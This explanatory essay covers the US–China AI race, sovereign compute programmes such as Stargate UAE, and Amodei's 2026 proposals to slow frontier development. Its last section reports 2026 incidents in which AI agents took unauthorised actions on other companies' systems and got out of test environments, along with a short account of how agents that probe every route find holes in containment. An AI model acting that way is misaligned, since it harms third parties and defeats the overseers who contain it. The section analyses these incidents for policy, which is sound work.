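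Washington could test China's intentions much better by offering a deal in which both countries slow equally, inspectors check them, and the chip rules stay as they are. Beijing had no such offer in September 2026. Amodei runs a company and could not make one for the US government, and President Trump was calling fears about AI a hoax.

### What spending and secrecy could reveal

A government with a secret plan would presumably leave it out of its public plans, so silence in those plans is only weak evidence that no such plan exists. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that China has a secret programme to reach superintelligence first. Suppose also that public plans would show no sign of such a programme 80% of the time if it existed and 95% of the time if it didn't. After finding no sign of one in the plans, this person should lower the estimate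 only to about 27%.

An observer learns more from behaviour that is hard to fake. If companies would publish their best models 20% of the time under a secret programme and 80% of the time without one, an observer who put the chance of a secret programme at 30% should lower it to about 10% after seeing them publish.

Provincial officials and state banks act on China's public plans, so the plans are decent evidence of where much of the money will go, even if they reveal little about what a few leaders privately want.

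In the classic case of secrecy revealing a weapons program, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed in 1942 that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he concluded that they were working on a bomb. Rendall and colleagues see nothing like that level of secrecy in AI today. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their strongest models, along with technical reports. A country that expected a decisive military advantage from its next model would be foolish to allow this.

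Some signs point the other way. Amadori and colleagues cite a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States because of security concerns. Beijing may be guarding secrets, or it may worry that the Americans will arrest or recruit its engineers. The openness may also be temporary, since free models win users for a company that is behind, and it might stop publishing if it took the lead.

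Amadori and colleagues also point to the Bank of China's announcement of a trillion yuan for AI over five years, which is about $140 billion, or some $28 billion a year. Five American companies plan to invest about 27 times that yearly amount in 2026. How China divides its compute matters more than the total. If the state began moving chips from chatbots, video services and surveillance into one huge cluster, that would suggest a sprint. In the demand-based estimate of Chinese compute described earlier, less than a quarter of the chips in use were training models.

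China's refusal to buy Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips is probably the best evidence that it is not in a sprint. Turning down so much computing power makes sense for a government that expects a long contest and wants its own chip industry, but not for one that expects the next two years to settle everything. Rendall and colleagues similarly observe that Washington's willingness to sell the H200 suggests it hasn't consistently been racing either.

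In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin accepts that the competition is real but questions the belief that the first country to reach AGI wins a permanent advantage. His view seems to fit the evidence better than calling the whole race a fiction.

The distinction between the two aims matters less for a pause than Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument might suggest. Even if China wanted only better factories, it would keep improving its models while the Americans waited. It might even reach superintelligence by gradually improving its commercial models, without anyone in Beijing deciding to race for it. The evidence about China's aims is therefore a good answer to the fear that China plans to dominate the world, but a much weaker answer to the fear that it would keep developing AI during an American pause.

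### How the argument spread in Washington

The idea of an AI arms race is fairly new. In 2018 the researchers Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding noted that the phrase "AI arms race" had fewer than 300 Google results before 2016 and more than 50,000 by the time they wrote. People were also writing more about AI in general, so the increase overstates how much the arms-race idea had spread.

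*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, is the most detailed account of who spread the race argument. It draws on a research paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, including the article's author and Transformer's editor. The article examines testimony, advertisements, commission reports and contracts from 2017 on, and finds that executives and officials used the same rivalry with China to support quite different policies.

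Companies first used the race argument to resist regulation. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that if the US restricted work on technologies like facial recognition, American companies would fall behind Chinese competitors. Two years earlier, he had jogged around Tiananmen Square, which Transformer calls a stunt to win over the Chinese government.

Defence contractors then used the rivalry to ask for military spending. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and the data company Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Biden administration used the rivalry to justify keeping chips out of China, and the Trump administration used it to justify removing domestic rules. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer that people in Washington can get anything done if they "attach the word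 China" to it.

Transformer's account shows convincingly that people who stood to gain made the race argument early and often, but it is less convincing about cause and effect. One of its examples is Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, who told a House subcommittee in July 2023 that the country quickest to bring AI into war would win. Transformer mentions this alongside a $249 million Pentagon deal that Scale won in 2022, but the testimony came after the deal and so can't have produced it. The Pentagon might also have spent more on AI because AI had become more useful.

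The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, collected similar material in *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race*, a timeline that runs from November 2017 to September 2023. It starts with a speech in which Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted that China would catch up by 2020 and dominate the AI industry by 2030. Many later entries are about antitrust law, which lets the government break up companies that are too powerful. In May 2019, Sheryl Sandberg of Facebook said that nobody was going to break up the Chinese companies. In September 2021, twelve former security officials warned in a letter that new antitrust laws would help China, and a week later the press reported that all twelve had ties to large technology companies.

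In a separate study, the AI Now Institute concludes that industry and security figures have cited the race with China to oppose antitrust and privacy rules and to ask for public money. In a later update, the institute describes a shift from resisting regulation toward seeking state support.

AI Now doesn't explain how it chose the timeline's entries, so readers can't use them to tell how common the argument was or whether it grew. Some entries, such as a ban on Chinese security cameras, aren't about resisting rules. Another shows that politicians can accept the rivalry and still regulate. In July 2021 President Biden ordered his government to promote competition at home and rejected the idea that America needed its own monopolies to stand up to foreign ones.

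Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, applied a more systematic method to a narrower body of material. She did a thematic analysis of all six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, which included 15 hours of testimony. She marked passages of one to six lines that expressed a general idea about AI, then grouped them into themes.

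Senators and executives repeatedly expressed three beliefs: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies building it serve the nation's values. China came up mostly in connection with the third, which Leach calls AI nationalism. The head of a company that detects faked videos warned the senators against copying China's state-driven regulation. Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the Communist Party's values, and he wanted AI that strengthens democracy.

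Leach quotes representative passages but doesn't count them, so her study shows that the argument was made, but not how often or whether it changed a vote. She also gives inconsistent counts of witnesses, writing that 21 people testified but that the technology industry supplied ten of sixteen participants. The industry's share would be just under half by the first count and nearly two-thirds by the second.

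She finds the testimony contradictory because witnesses called AI both unstoppable and too fragile to survive strict rules. The witnesses could answer that nobody can stop AI worldwide but that one country can easily lose its place in the field. This answer is consistent, but it relies entirely on the claim that another country would take over.

The hearings also don't fit the idea that talk of China always leads to weaker rules, since Sam Altman asked for licensing at the first one.

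### Safety advocates and the race

People worried about AI safety also helped spread the argument. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list both Amodei and Altman among the industry leaders who want democracies to reach AGI before authoritarian states do. Transformer gives more detail on the money and officials involved.

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has long funded work on AI risk, supported two research organisations that shaped policy on China, RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It also funded a programme that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies, and once gave OpenAI $30 million. Open Philanthropy's founder joined Anthropic in 2025. Transformer, citing Wired, traces the key work on the October 2022 export controls to a small group with connections to CSET and the White House science office. One member of the group, Jason Matheny,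 had earlier studied threats to human survival at Oxford.

The article discloses that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder. This could bias the account, but it probably doesn't explain the criticism of Open Philanthropy.

Someone who expects AGI soon and thinks it dangerous might want both safety and export controls, because holding China back could give American laboratories time to be careful, as a longer lead does in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. The controls are also a regulation that cost Nvidia a great deal of business, so the theory that the race argument simply serves the technology industry can't explain them.

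NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* observes that Amodei's wish for tighter controls has made safety inseparable from the rivalry with China. Global Times called his proposal a "Cold War playbook". Chinese officials who worry about losing control of AI will find it hard to defend a safety proposal that comes with restrictions on their own country.

### When the source of an argument matters

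The race argument might be correct even if everyone who makes it profits from it. The chips, power stations and models described earlier exist regardless of who cites them. But outsiders find it harder to check the claim that China intends to dominate, so they rely more on the word of the people making it.

Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry to earlier groups that had special access to information and an interest in exaggerating a foreign threat. The "missile gap" of the late 1950s is an example. The US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years, but satellite photographs in 1961 showed only a handful. The Air Force wanted more missiles, and nobody without access to secret intelligence could easily correct its forecast.

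Over the years, people have applied the argument to facial recognition, antitrust, copyright, military budgets and state AI laws. China's progress can't be equally relevant to all of these, which is another reason for caution.

### Can the argument make itself true?

Ó hÉigeartaigh mainly fears that China will start racing because Americans keep saying that it already is. In the models where a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, each government's beliefs about the other determine which one happens, so such claims can strongly affect the outcome.

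Chips provide the clearest evidence. Chan identifies two sets of American restrictions that greatly sped up China's chip programme. The first Trump administration cut Huawei off from the Taiwanese factories that made its chips and kept the most advanced chip-making machines out of China. The Biden administration added export controls in 2022 and 2023. Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese companies had 41%. China's latest Five-Year Plan promises "extraordinary measures" to overcome the controls, and Chan compares the effort to the Manhattan Project.

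Rhodium Group, a research firm, describes a "snowball effect" in which each American restriction leads China to escalate. It warns that a cornered China may look for leverage elsewhere, including in the Taiwan Strait.

But China wanted to make its own chips well before either set of American restrictions. It founded its two largest chip manufacturers in the 1990s and in 2000, and its plan to lead the industry dates from 2014. The controls made an existing programme bigger and more urgent. They also produced a race to make chips. That isn't yet a race to superintelligence, though a country with plenty of chips could begin one quickly.

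There is much less evidence that words alone have had this effect. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI, which should have alarmed Chinese leaders more than any executive's essay. China's AI Plus targets, which came nine months later, were still about adoption. Chinese leaders may have noticed that Congress didn't fund the project. They may also have reacted in ways that outsiders can't see.

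The United States and China have influenced each other's thinking about an AI race. China's 2017 plan came nine months after the Obama White House published its own AI strategy, and American alarm about a race followed. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), Chinese experts complain that Washington treats AI as a contest with one winner. Other experts in the same newspaper describe every American position as an attempt to hold China down, which encourages Chinese readers to see AI as much the same kind of contest.

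Once a self-fulfilling prophecy has come true, it is hard to undo by showing that it began as a mistake. If the United States lifted its chip controls, China would probably keep building its own chip factories, because it now knows that the United States could cut off the supply again.

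## National compute programmes and what sovereignty they buy

Other governments have learned from China's experience with American chip controls, which also affect countries that are not rivals of the United States. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study of what companies sell as "sovereign AI", reports that controls on Nvidia's chips delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. Governments also want domestic compute to build up local industry, to have models that work well in their own languages, and to gain a say in international rules.

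Companies encourage national compute programmes. In November 2023 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Paris conference that every country needed sovereign AI. Sovereign AI sales now reportedly bring in about $30 billion, or 14% of Nvidia's revenue.

Sovereign compute, strictly defined, is compute that a state can keep using and controlling without another state's permission. Brookings (2026) concludes that almost no country could achieve this at every level, because a few suppliers in different countries control the minerals, chips, networks and models. So it makes more sense to ask which kinds of control a programme provides.

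### The layers of control

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) separates three things that people often confuse: where a data centre is, which country's company owns it, and which country's company supplied its chips. For AI, it also matters whose law can cut off the service and whose models run on the chips.

Hawkins and colleagues counted the data-centre clusters of nine cloud companies, three each from the United States, China and Europe, which together hold about 70% of the world market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, 132 of the 225 clusters had AI chips, and these were in only 33 countries. Twenty-four of those countries had chips suitable for training models, and the other nine had chips suitable only for running finished ones. Of the 33 countries, only Brazil is in South America and only South Africa is in Africa.

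If sovereignty also requires domestic companies to own the data centres, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualify. Requiring domestic chips as well would narrow the list further. Most of the chips came from Nvidia, which has them made in Taiwan, so even the United States depends on foreign manufacturing.

The study is a better guide to who depends on whom than to how much compute anyone has. It counts clusters regardless of size, so the European Union has 27 to the United States' 26, although the United States has far more AI compute. It also leaves out small local providers, as its authors acknowledge, and clusters that companies build for their own use.

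A government's legal power over its cloud companies doesn't depend on where their data centres are. *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2025) explains that two American laws can give US authorities access to data held by American companies anywhere in the world, and that China's National Intelligence Law probably has a similar effect. Both governments could also order their companies to stop serving a foreign customer. In July 2025 an Indian oil refiner, Nayara Energy, lost its Microsoft email for several days because of European sanctions. Even a brief accident at one Amazon data centre in Virginia in 2021 froze banking apps, warehouses and robot vacuum cleaners across the eastern United States.

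### Stargate UAE, layer by layer

Stargate UAE is the first gigawatt of a planned five-gigawatt campus near Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati AI company, is building it with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* puts the cost of this first phase at $30 billion. Cabral (2026), in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*, reports that the Emirati AI minister gave nearly the same figure for the whole campus in January 2026. The chips for a single gigawatt cost tens of billions of dollars, so the figure more plausibly covers only the first phase.

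| Layer | What the UAE controls | What stays with the United States or its companies |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The land, the power supply and physical security | Very little |
| Ownership and operation | The site, through G42, which the president's brother controls | Oracle and OpenAI run the cluster |
| Chips | Physical possession of the chips already delivered | Design, software support and the supply of replacements |
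| Law | Emirati law applies on the site | Export licences, and legal power over the American operators |
| Models | Its own models, including Jais and K2 Think | OpenAI's models, which customers can't inspect or alter |

In return for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States. The UAE's right to import advanced chips without a separate licence for each purchase expires around April 2027, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026).

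Because the campus is on its territory, the UAE could physically seize it, whatever the contracts say. Aschenbrenner feared that a Gulf government might do this to a data centre. The UAE could then run open-weight models on the chips for years, but it would get no replacements as they aged and would lose access to OpenAI's next models. American leverage is therefore mostly over the campus's future supply of chips and models.

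Independence is hard to measure at the model layer. Developers at a university in Abu Dhabi built the first version of K2 Think on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They could alter that model freely and Alibaba couldn't take it back, so in practice they had more control than a subscription to an American model would have given them. Meanwhile Emirati institutions are relying more on OpenAI. In November 2026 the state oil company, ADNOC, agreed to use OpenAI's software to coordinate production and trading, according to UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026), a report in Polish. ADNOC already had a system based on a 70-billion-parameter model and more than 50 years of its own data.

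Electricity is the UAE's strongest contribution. At full load, the first gigawatt would use almost three times as much electricity as all the country's data centres do now, and the whole campus would use as much as a quarter of what the country now consumes. State-backed companies plan the power stations, the grid and much of the demand together, so they can build quickly. One project, due in 2027, combines 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels with enough batteries to deliver one gigawatt day and night.

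War has made the UAE a less attractive location. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Reuters' sources say officials now want to spread the campus over several sites, some underground. Each site would need its own grid connection and backup power, and training works best when the chips are close together.

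The builders say they are on schedule. By August they had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and were fitting them out, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). They planned to hand over this capacity by the end of the year, but The National reported in late October that it was unclear how far the first phase had got.

### Programmes in Europe, Britain, India and the Gulf

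Other governments are spending less and keeping more of the ownership at home. The sums below aren't directly comparable, because the Emirati figure is the total cost of a project, while the others are mostly public contributions.

| Programme | Money | Size | Main dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI gigafactories | €20 billion fund, announced in 2025 | Up to five sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each | Foreign chips |
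| UK public compute | Up to £2 billion by 2030 | Research compute to grow 20-fold | Foreign chips, and American cloud companies for much of the rest |
| IndiaAI Mission | 103.7 billion rupees, about $1.2 billion, for all its work | About 38,000 chips in early 2026, with 20,000 more planned | Foreign chips |
| Stargate UAE | About $30 billion | One gigawatt, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026 | American chips, licences, operators and models |

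The five European gigafactories together would hold about as many chips as Nvidia makes in a month, based on Epoch AI's estimate of its 2026 output. India's 38,000 chips equal about two and a half days of that output. These programmes could support many researchers and companies, but they wouldn't put their owners level with the leading American laboratories.

India's government rents chips from private data-centre companies and offers them to researchers and start-ups at subsidised prices, so the state doesn't have to run a supercomputer itself. The IndiaAI budget also pays for datasets, training and start-up finance (The Daily Jagran, 2026).

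Britain's experience shows the risk of counting a foreign company's project as national capacity. OpenAI announced Stargate UK in September 2025 and had shelved it by the following summer. Meinhardt and colleagues call this a sharp blow to Britain's sovereign AI ambitions. The country's publicly funded supercomputers weren't affected. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Behind AI, a massive infrastructure is changing geopolitics* suggests Britain might accept its reliance on American cloud companies and manage it politically, since even its intelligence agencies reportedly keep secrets on Amazon's platform.

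Saudi Arabia has a plan closer in scale to the UAE's. Its state AI company, Humain, set a goal of 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2030. In November 2025 the US government allowed Humain and the UAE's G42 to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips, a small fraction of what either plan requires. The Gulf states can raise the money and build the power stations, but the US government decides how quickly they can get the chips.

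### What Washington and Beijing offer

In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme for exporting complete American AI systems. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security measures and applications, and federal agencies can help with loans and guarantees. The aim is for American technology to become the standard before Chinese technology does. Some officials use the same reasoning to support selling chips to China.

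A complete package is convenient for a country with few engineers, but it gives American companies control of nearly every layer, so the customer can't easily replace one part. OpenAI has a related scheme, "OpenAI for Countries", which it coordinates with the American government and presents as a democratic alternative to authoritarian AI. Meinhardt and colleagues counted 18 of these partnerships in June 2026. The scheme's first major data-centre partner was the UAE, which the research group Freedom House rates "not free".

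China's offer relies more on free models. According to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), supplying AI to much of the developing world would give China influence over technical standards and leverage over the countries that rely on it. In July 2026 Xi Jinping offered to help developing countries build up their AI. At a later summit of BRICS, a group that includes China, India, Brazil and Russia, he proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform.

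The models and the cloud would create different kinds of dependence. A country that downloads an open-weight model can keep it even if it quarrels with Beijing, though it may have to retrain the model to remove Chinese political restrictions. Whoever runs a shared cloud could switch it off or search it. The cloud would also need a lot of chips, and Chinese factories can't yet make enough for China, so for now the models are the more credible part of the offer.

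Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2026 that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of what he calls superintelligence, while Xi has called for international cooperation on AI. Both governments want other countries to adopt their rules along with their technology. But a country that does so gains no say in how fast frontier AI develops, because the laboratories that set the pace remain in the United States and China.

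Data centres in other countries matter to a pause or a treaty because a limit on American training runs would be easy to avoid if companies could move the work to Abu Dhabi. Washington could probably prevent this, because it licenses the chips and has authority over the American companies that use them. Data centres abroad would give inspectors more sites to visit, but they wouldn't add many governments able to supply frontier chips.

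### Growth, security and bargaining power

The economic case for domestic compute is often weak, because people can use computers abroad. The World Bank describes compute as highly tradable and estimates that the United States accounts for 87% of global cloud exports. A hospital can benefit from a model in a foreign data centre, as it can from an imported scanner. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* argues that countries that are slow to use AI will lose competitiveness and eventually some of their sovereignty. If so, spending on chips could do harm by taking money from training and adoption.

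Much of the money spent on a data centre also leaves the country at once, to pay for imported chips. Whether buying them is worthwhile depends largely on how busy they are. As an illustration, suppose a chip and its share of the building cost $50,000 and last five years, or 43,800 hours, and that a similar chip rents for $2.50 an hour. Ignoring electricity and staff, buying is cheaper only if the chip is in use for more than

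50,000 / (43,800 × 2.50) = 46% of the time

If only 20% of hours were useful, the share ChinaTalk assumed for China's chips, each useful hour would cost $5.71, more than twice the rental price. Use this low can leave a government with the stranded investment that Brookings warns about.

The case is better for a country with cheap power that plans to sell compute abroad. The UAE's ambassador in Washington said the country's new AI campus could serve "roughly half the world's population", according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). That claim is promotional, but selling compute powered by local energy is at least a recognisable export business.

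Home compute protects against some security risks and increases others. It helps if an undersea cable breaks or a foreign government orders its companies to stop exporting services, but not if an American company runs the data centre and obeys such an order. A data centre at home is also within reach of a neighbour's missiles. Just before Russia's invasion in 2022, Ukraine changed its law so that it could move government data to clouds abroad, where it would be safer.

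Bargaining power depends on having alternatives. Lehdonvirta and colleagues mapped the data centres of the six largest American and Chinese cloud companies in October 2023 and compared their locations with trade, security ties and past conflicts. Countries that imported more from either power tended to host more of its cloud centres. Countries with a history of conflict with either power were much less likely to host that power's companies, even after allowing for trade. Lehdonvirta and colleagues infer that smaller countries have more say than the great powers in which power's companies they host.

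Their evidence is a set of correlations, and it predates the contest over AI chips in the Gulf. The UAE's promise to cut its AI ties with China looks much more like a response to pressure from a great power. In making it, the UAE also gave up the option of working with China, which had helped it bargain. In May 2026 its ambassador said, "We are not hedging." That may reassure Washington, but it leaves the UAE with less to threaten when its import terms expire. Its remaining leverage is that American companies want its money and electricity.

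### Whether pooled or rented compute would do

Governments worried about foreign control can rent compute on stricter terms. Meinhardt and colleagues describe three arrangements:

| Arrangement | What it protects against | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| An American company runs the cloud, but data stays in the country and customers can hold the encryption keys | Much ordinary access to data | American law still applies to the operator |
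| A local company runs the cloud with American technology | Most foreign demands for data | Updates and replacement parts come from abroad |
| The cloud is disconnected from the provider's network, and sometimes from the internet | Remote shutdown | Chips and software age, and some hidden dependence may survive |

Microsoft and Amazon have promised to challenge in court any order to suspend their European services. The promise has some value, but it implies that the arrangement still leaves them subject to such an order.

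The Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* proposes that countries pool a modest amount of compute as a fallback. The pool wouldn't replace American suppliers, but it would let governments withstand a break with them, which would make those governments' rules harder to ignore.

The fallback could be small. The ChinaTalk estimate described earlier is that all of China's AI applications need the equivalent of 237,000 H100 chips running continuously. At the same rate of use per person, a country of 70 million would need about 12,000, or some 21,500 if chips are in use 55% of the time. At $50,000 each, 21,500 chips would cost about $1.1 billion. This figure is very rough and demand is growing fast, but it is a small part of the cost of Stargate UAE. The country could run open-weight models on these chips, but however many chips it owned, it would need the developer's permission to run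 a private frontier model.

Pooling would make the fallback cheaper still, since countries that each need a chip 30% of the time could share one if they needed it at different times. In a crisis they would probably all need the pool at once, so they would have to agree in advance on who had priority. The country that housed the chips could also deny the others access. And a pool of Nvidia chips would still depend on American export policy for replacements.

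### Sovereignty as a reason to build and to regulate

Governments use the word "sovereignty" to speed up construction. Objections about water, power lines or cost seem minor when a data centre is treated as a matter of national independence. Hawkins and colleagues point out that attracting data centres makes a country's supply of compute more secure but also uses more of its energy, water and land. A government that shortens planning procedures for an American-run data centre gains some control because the site is on its territory, but it gains no control over the chips or models.

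Policymakers also use sovereignty to justify restrictions. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying* describes four tiers in the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act, with stricter requirements for European ownership and location as the work becomes more sensitive. The aim is to keep foreign cloud companies away from the most sensitive data.

CSIS's *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum* argues that countries can have sovereign AI without a sovereign cloud. *European AI Sovereignty Meets the Silicon Shortage* (2026), from the law and economics research centre ICLE, focuses more on the risks of rules that limit who may train models, run them or sell access to them in Europe. ICLE argues elsewhere that large American buyers have already reserved much of the world's best computing capacity for years ahead. Europeans therefore pay the market price, and a ban on foreign providers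 would mostly hurt European customers. This is a strong objection to a broad ban on frontier services, but a weaker one to keeping police or medical records with a European company, because that work rarely needs the best model.

Ownership rules can make safety rules easier to enforce. A government can send inspectors into a data centre on its own territory, and it can order a local operator to switch a model off without asking Washington. Its threat to do so is more believable if hospitals and public offices have another model they can use immediately. Ownership rules don't make AI safe, though, since a European company can run a dangerous model as easily as an American one.

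## The 2026 incidents, the slowdown proposals and the elections

In the summer of 2026 several AI laboratories disclosed that their agents had taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems, some of which belonged to other companies. Nobody was hurt, and the best-known incident did little economic damage. But by September the head of a leading laboratory was asking the whole industry to slow down, and in November two political networks with money from AI companies or their investors opposed each other in the midterm elections.

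### Security failures and failures of control

Techno-optimists can reasonably describe the incidents as ordinary security failures. On this reading, companies gave powerful programs access to tools, contained them poorly and didn't watch them closely enough. They can cite the Morris worm, a program that a graduate student released in 1988. It spread much faster than he intended and disabled perhaps a tenth of the computers on the internet. The United States set up an emergency team to coordinate repairs, and the internet kept growing. On this view, the laboratories should likewise repair their test environments, limit what agents can reach and pay for any damage.

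The worm, however, only carried out steps that its author had written, while the agents found steps that nobody had given them. Containing agents therefore takes better security. If one test environment in a hundred has a hole in it by mistake, a program that never looks for holes will hardly ever go through one, and a company can run thousands of tests without trouble. An agent that tries every route would get out about ten times in a thousand tests. The engineering is equally careless in both cases, so an escape can be both a security failure and a failure of control.

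Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, says it doesn't matter whether the hacks came from an uncontrollable technology or from "good old-fashioned industry-wide negligence", because the danger is real either way. But the cause does matter for the remedy, since a few months of repairs should be enough if negligence was the whole cause. The security reading will look right if incidents stop after the repairs even as models improve, but not if better agents keep finding new ways out.

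The incidents also bear on the prediction that markets will make AI safe. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote in September that the market already punishes models that act without authority. Some evidence supports this. Asianet Newsable's *AI Debate* quotes Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, as saying that his lab is rapidly increasing the share of its effort devoted to alignment, the work of making models reliably do what people want.

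But the policy specialist Aditya Sinha points out in a New Indian Express column, *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, that the agents in the best-known incident attacked third parties, not customers. A customer may be happy with an agent that finishes its task, even if it harms a stranger in the process. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, and customers' choices don't correct it.

None of this tests what Andreessen expects from AI for jobs or growth, and it is weak evidence about human extinction. But it has produced something close to the testable claim he asked for. Amodei wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a group of more capable agents with the same misalignment could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If this hasn't happened by September 2027, that won't refute him, because he said only that agents could do it, and companies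 may have improved their safeguards by then. Evaluators could still test whether agents have the abilities he predicted, without giving them access to real systems.

### Amodei's two essays

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. He wrote it because of the incidents and because of recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps to build the next. He thinks this has made AI advance drastically faster since about the start of the summer and could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

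Amodei proposed three steps. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. The evaluators would examine the company's finished models and how it trains them, and would report incidents. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. Anthropic immediately committed to this step, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

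The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need the government's help, because competition law restricts what rival companies may agree to. The third step is to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, above all China's. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) describes possible agreements ranging from a ban on certain dangerous uses, through common tests and a global standards body, to a speed limit on self-improvement. Amodei thinks a broad limit on the rate of AI development would be much harder to agree on, because each side would gain so much by cheating.

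Companies would use the extra time to improve their safety methods. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists more careful operations, longer testing, and work on alignment and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

Part 2 followed on 30 November and outlined a federal law. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use one internally. Amodei kept the outside tests he had proposed in June, and would now let the government block training runs and internal use as well as releases. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. He wants states to stay free to set stricter rules in most areas, and doesn't want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits.

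The most original part is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company develops a significantly more capable model, during which it couldn't use that model to improve future ones. If a company produced such a model every four months and had to wait three, its researchers would have to work with the previous model for most of that time, so each gain in ability would take longer to feed into the next. A company might try to avoid the rule by making many small improvements, none of which counts as significant.

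Anthropic also took two steps by itself. It adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment and delayed one pretraining run by six weeks (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data.

### How much time the American lead allows

Bauschard (2026) reports in *The Race to What?* that Amodei thinks democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their companies' lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow down any more, he expects the Chinese projects to pull ahead, take the risks that American companies were avoiding, and perhaps gain the power to dominate democracies militarily.

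Simple arithmetic gives the size of this allowance. If China continues at full speed and the United States moves at a fraction s of full speed, a lead of L months lasts for

L / (1 − s) months

| American speed | A 7-month lead lasts | A 13-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70 months | 130 months |
| 80% | 35 months | 65 months |
| 50% | 14 months | 26 months |
| 0% (a pause) | 7 months | 13 months |

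A gentle slowdown can therefore go on for years. But in every row, the country has gained exactly L months over going at full speed by the time its lead is gone. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities. A lead of about seven months is too short for that under his own limit, unless the lead grows or China slows down too.

China might slow down unintentionally, since its developers would have fewer new American models to copy. ChinaTalk puts their lag at 13 or 14 months if they couldn't follow the Americans at all. By its estimate, limits on compute or on automated research would use up a good part of the American lead but probably not all of it, and holding finished models back from the public would use up even less. If copying saves Chinese companies about six months, and American companies delay their releases by six months, Chinese companies lose about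 six months of new models to copy. Holding models back isn't pacing, however, since the laboratories' own abilities would keep growing.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) is also optimistic. He puts the American advantage in AI compute at nine to one and argues that it becomes more valuable as AI improves, because more compute can then run more AI researchers and workers. If he is right, the United States could slow down now and still progress faster than China later. The advantage is less useful during a waiting period that stops companies from using their newest models as researchers. Parrack also considers how the argument might fail, for instance if China pooled its chips and the United States didn't, or if export controls broke down.

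Amodei wants to widen the lead as well as use it. He expects tighter chip controls and better protection of model weights to widen it over the next three to five years. In Part 2 he backs three bills on export controls, which Mowshowitz also supports.

Washington may find these measures difficult. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* explains that American data centres depend on many Chinese components and that Beijing can respond by restricting rare earths, metals that American weapons makers need. Trump and Amodei both want to keep China behind, but Trump hasn't used harsher measures against smuggling in Southeast Asia.

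The column in The New Indian Express objects that Amodei asks the United States to slow down while widening its lead. The two requests are consistent, since a longer lead allows a longer slowdown. But they make the third step harder, because China would have to cooperate with a country that was trying to hold it back. The column draws on the race model of Roussel and colleagues to argue that the trailing country stops racing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. It criticizes Amodei for giving three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing.

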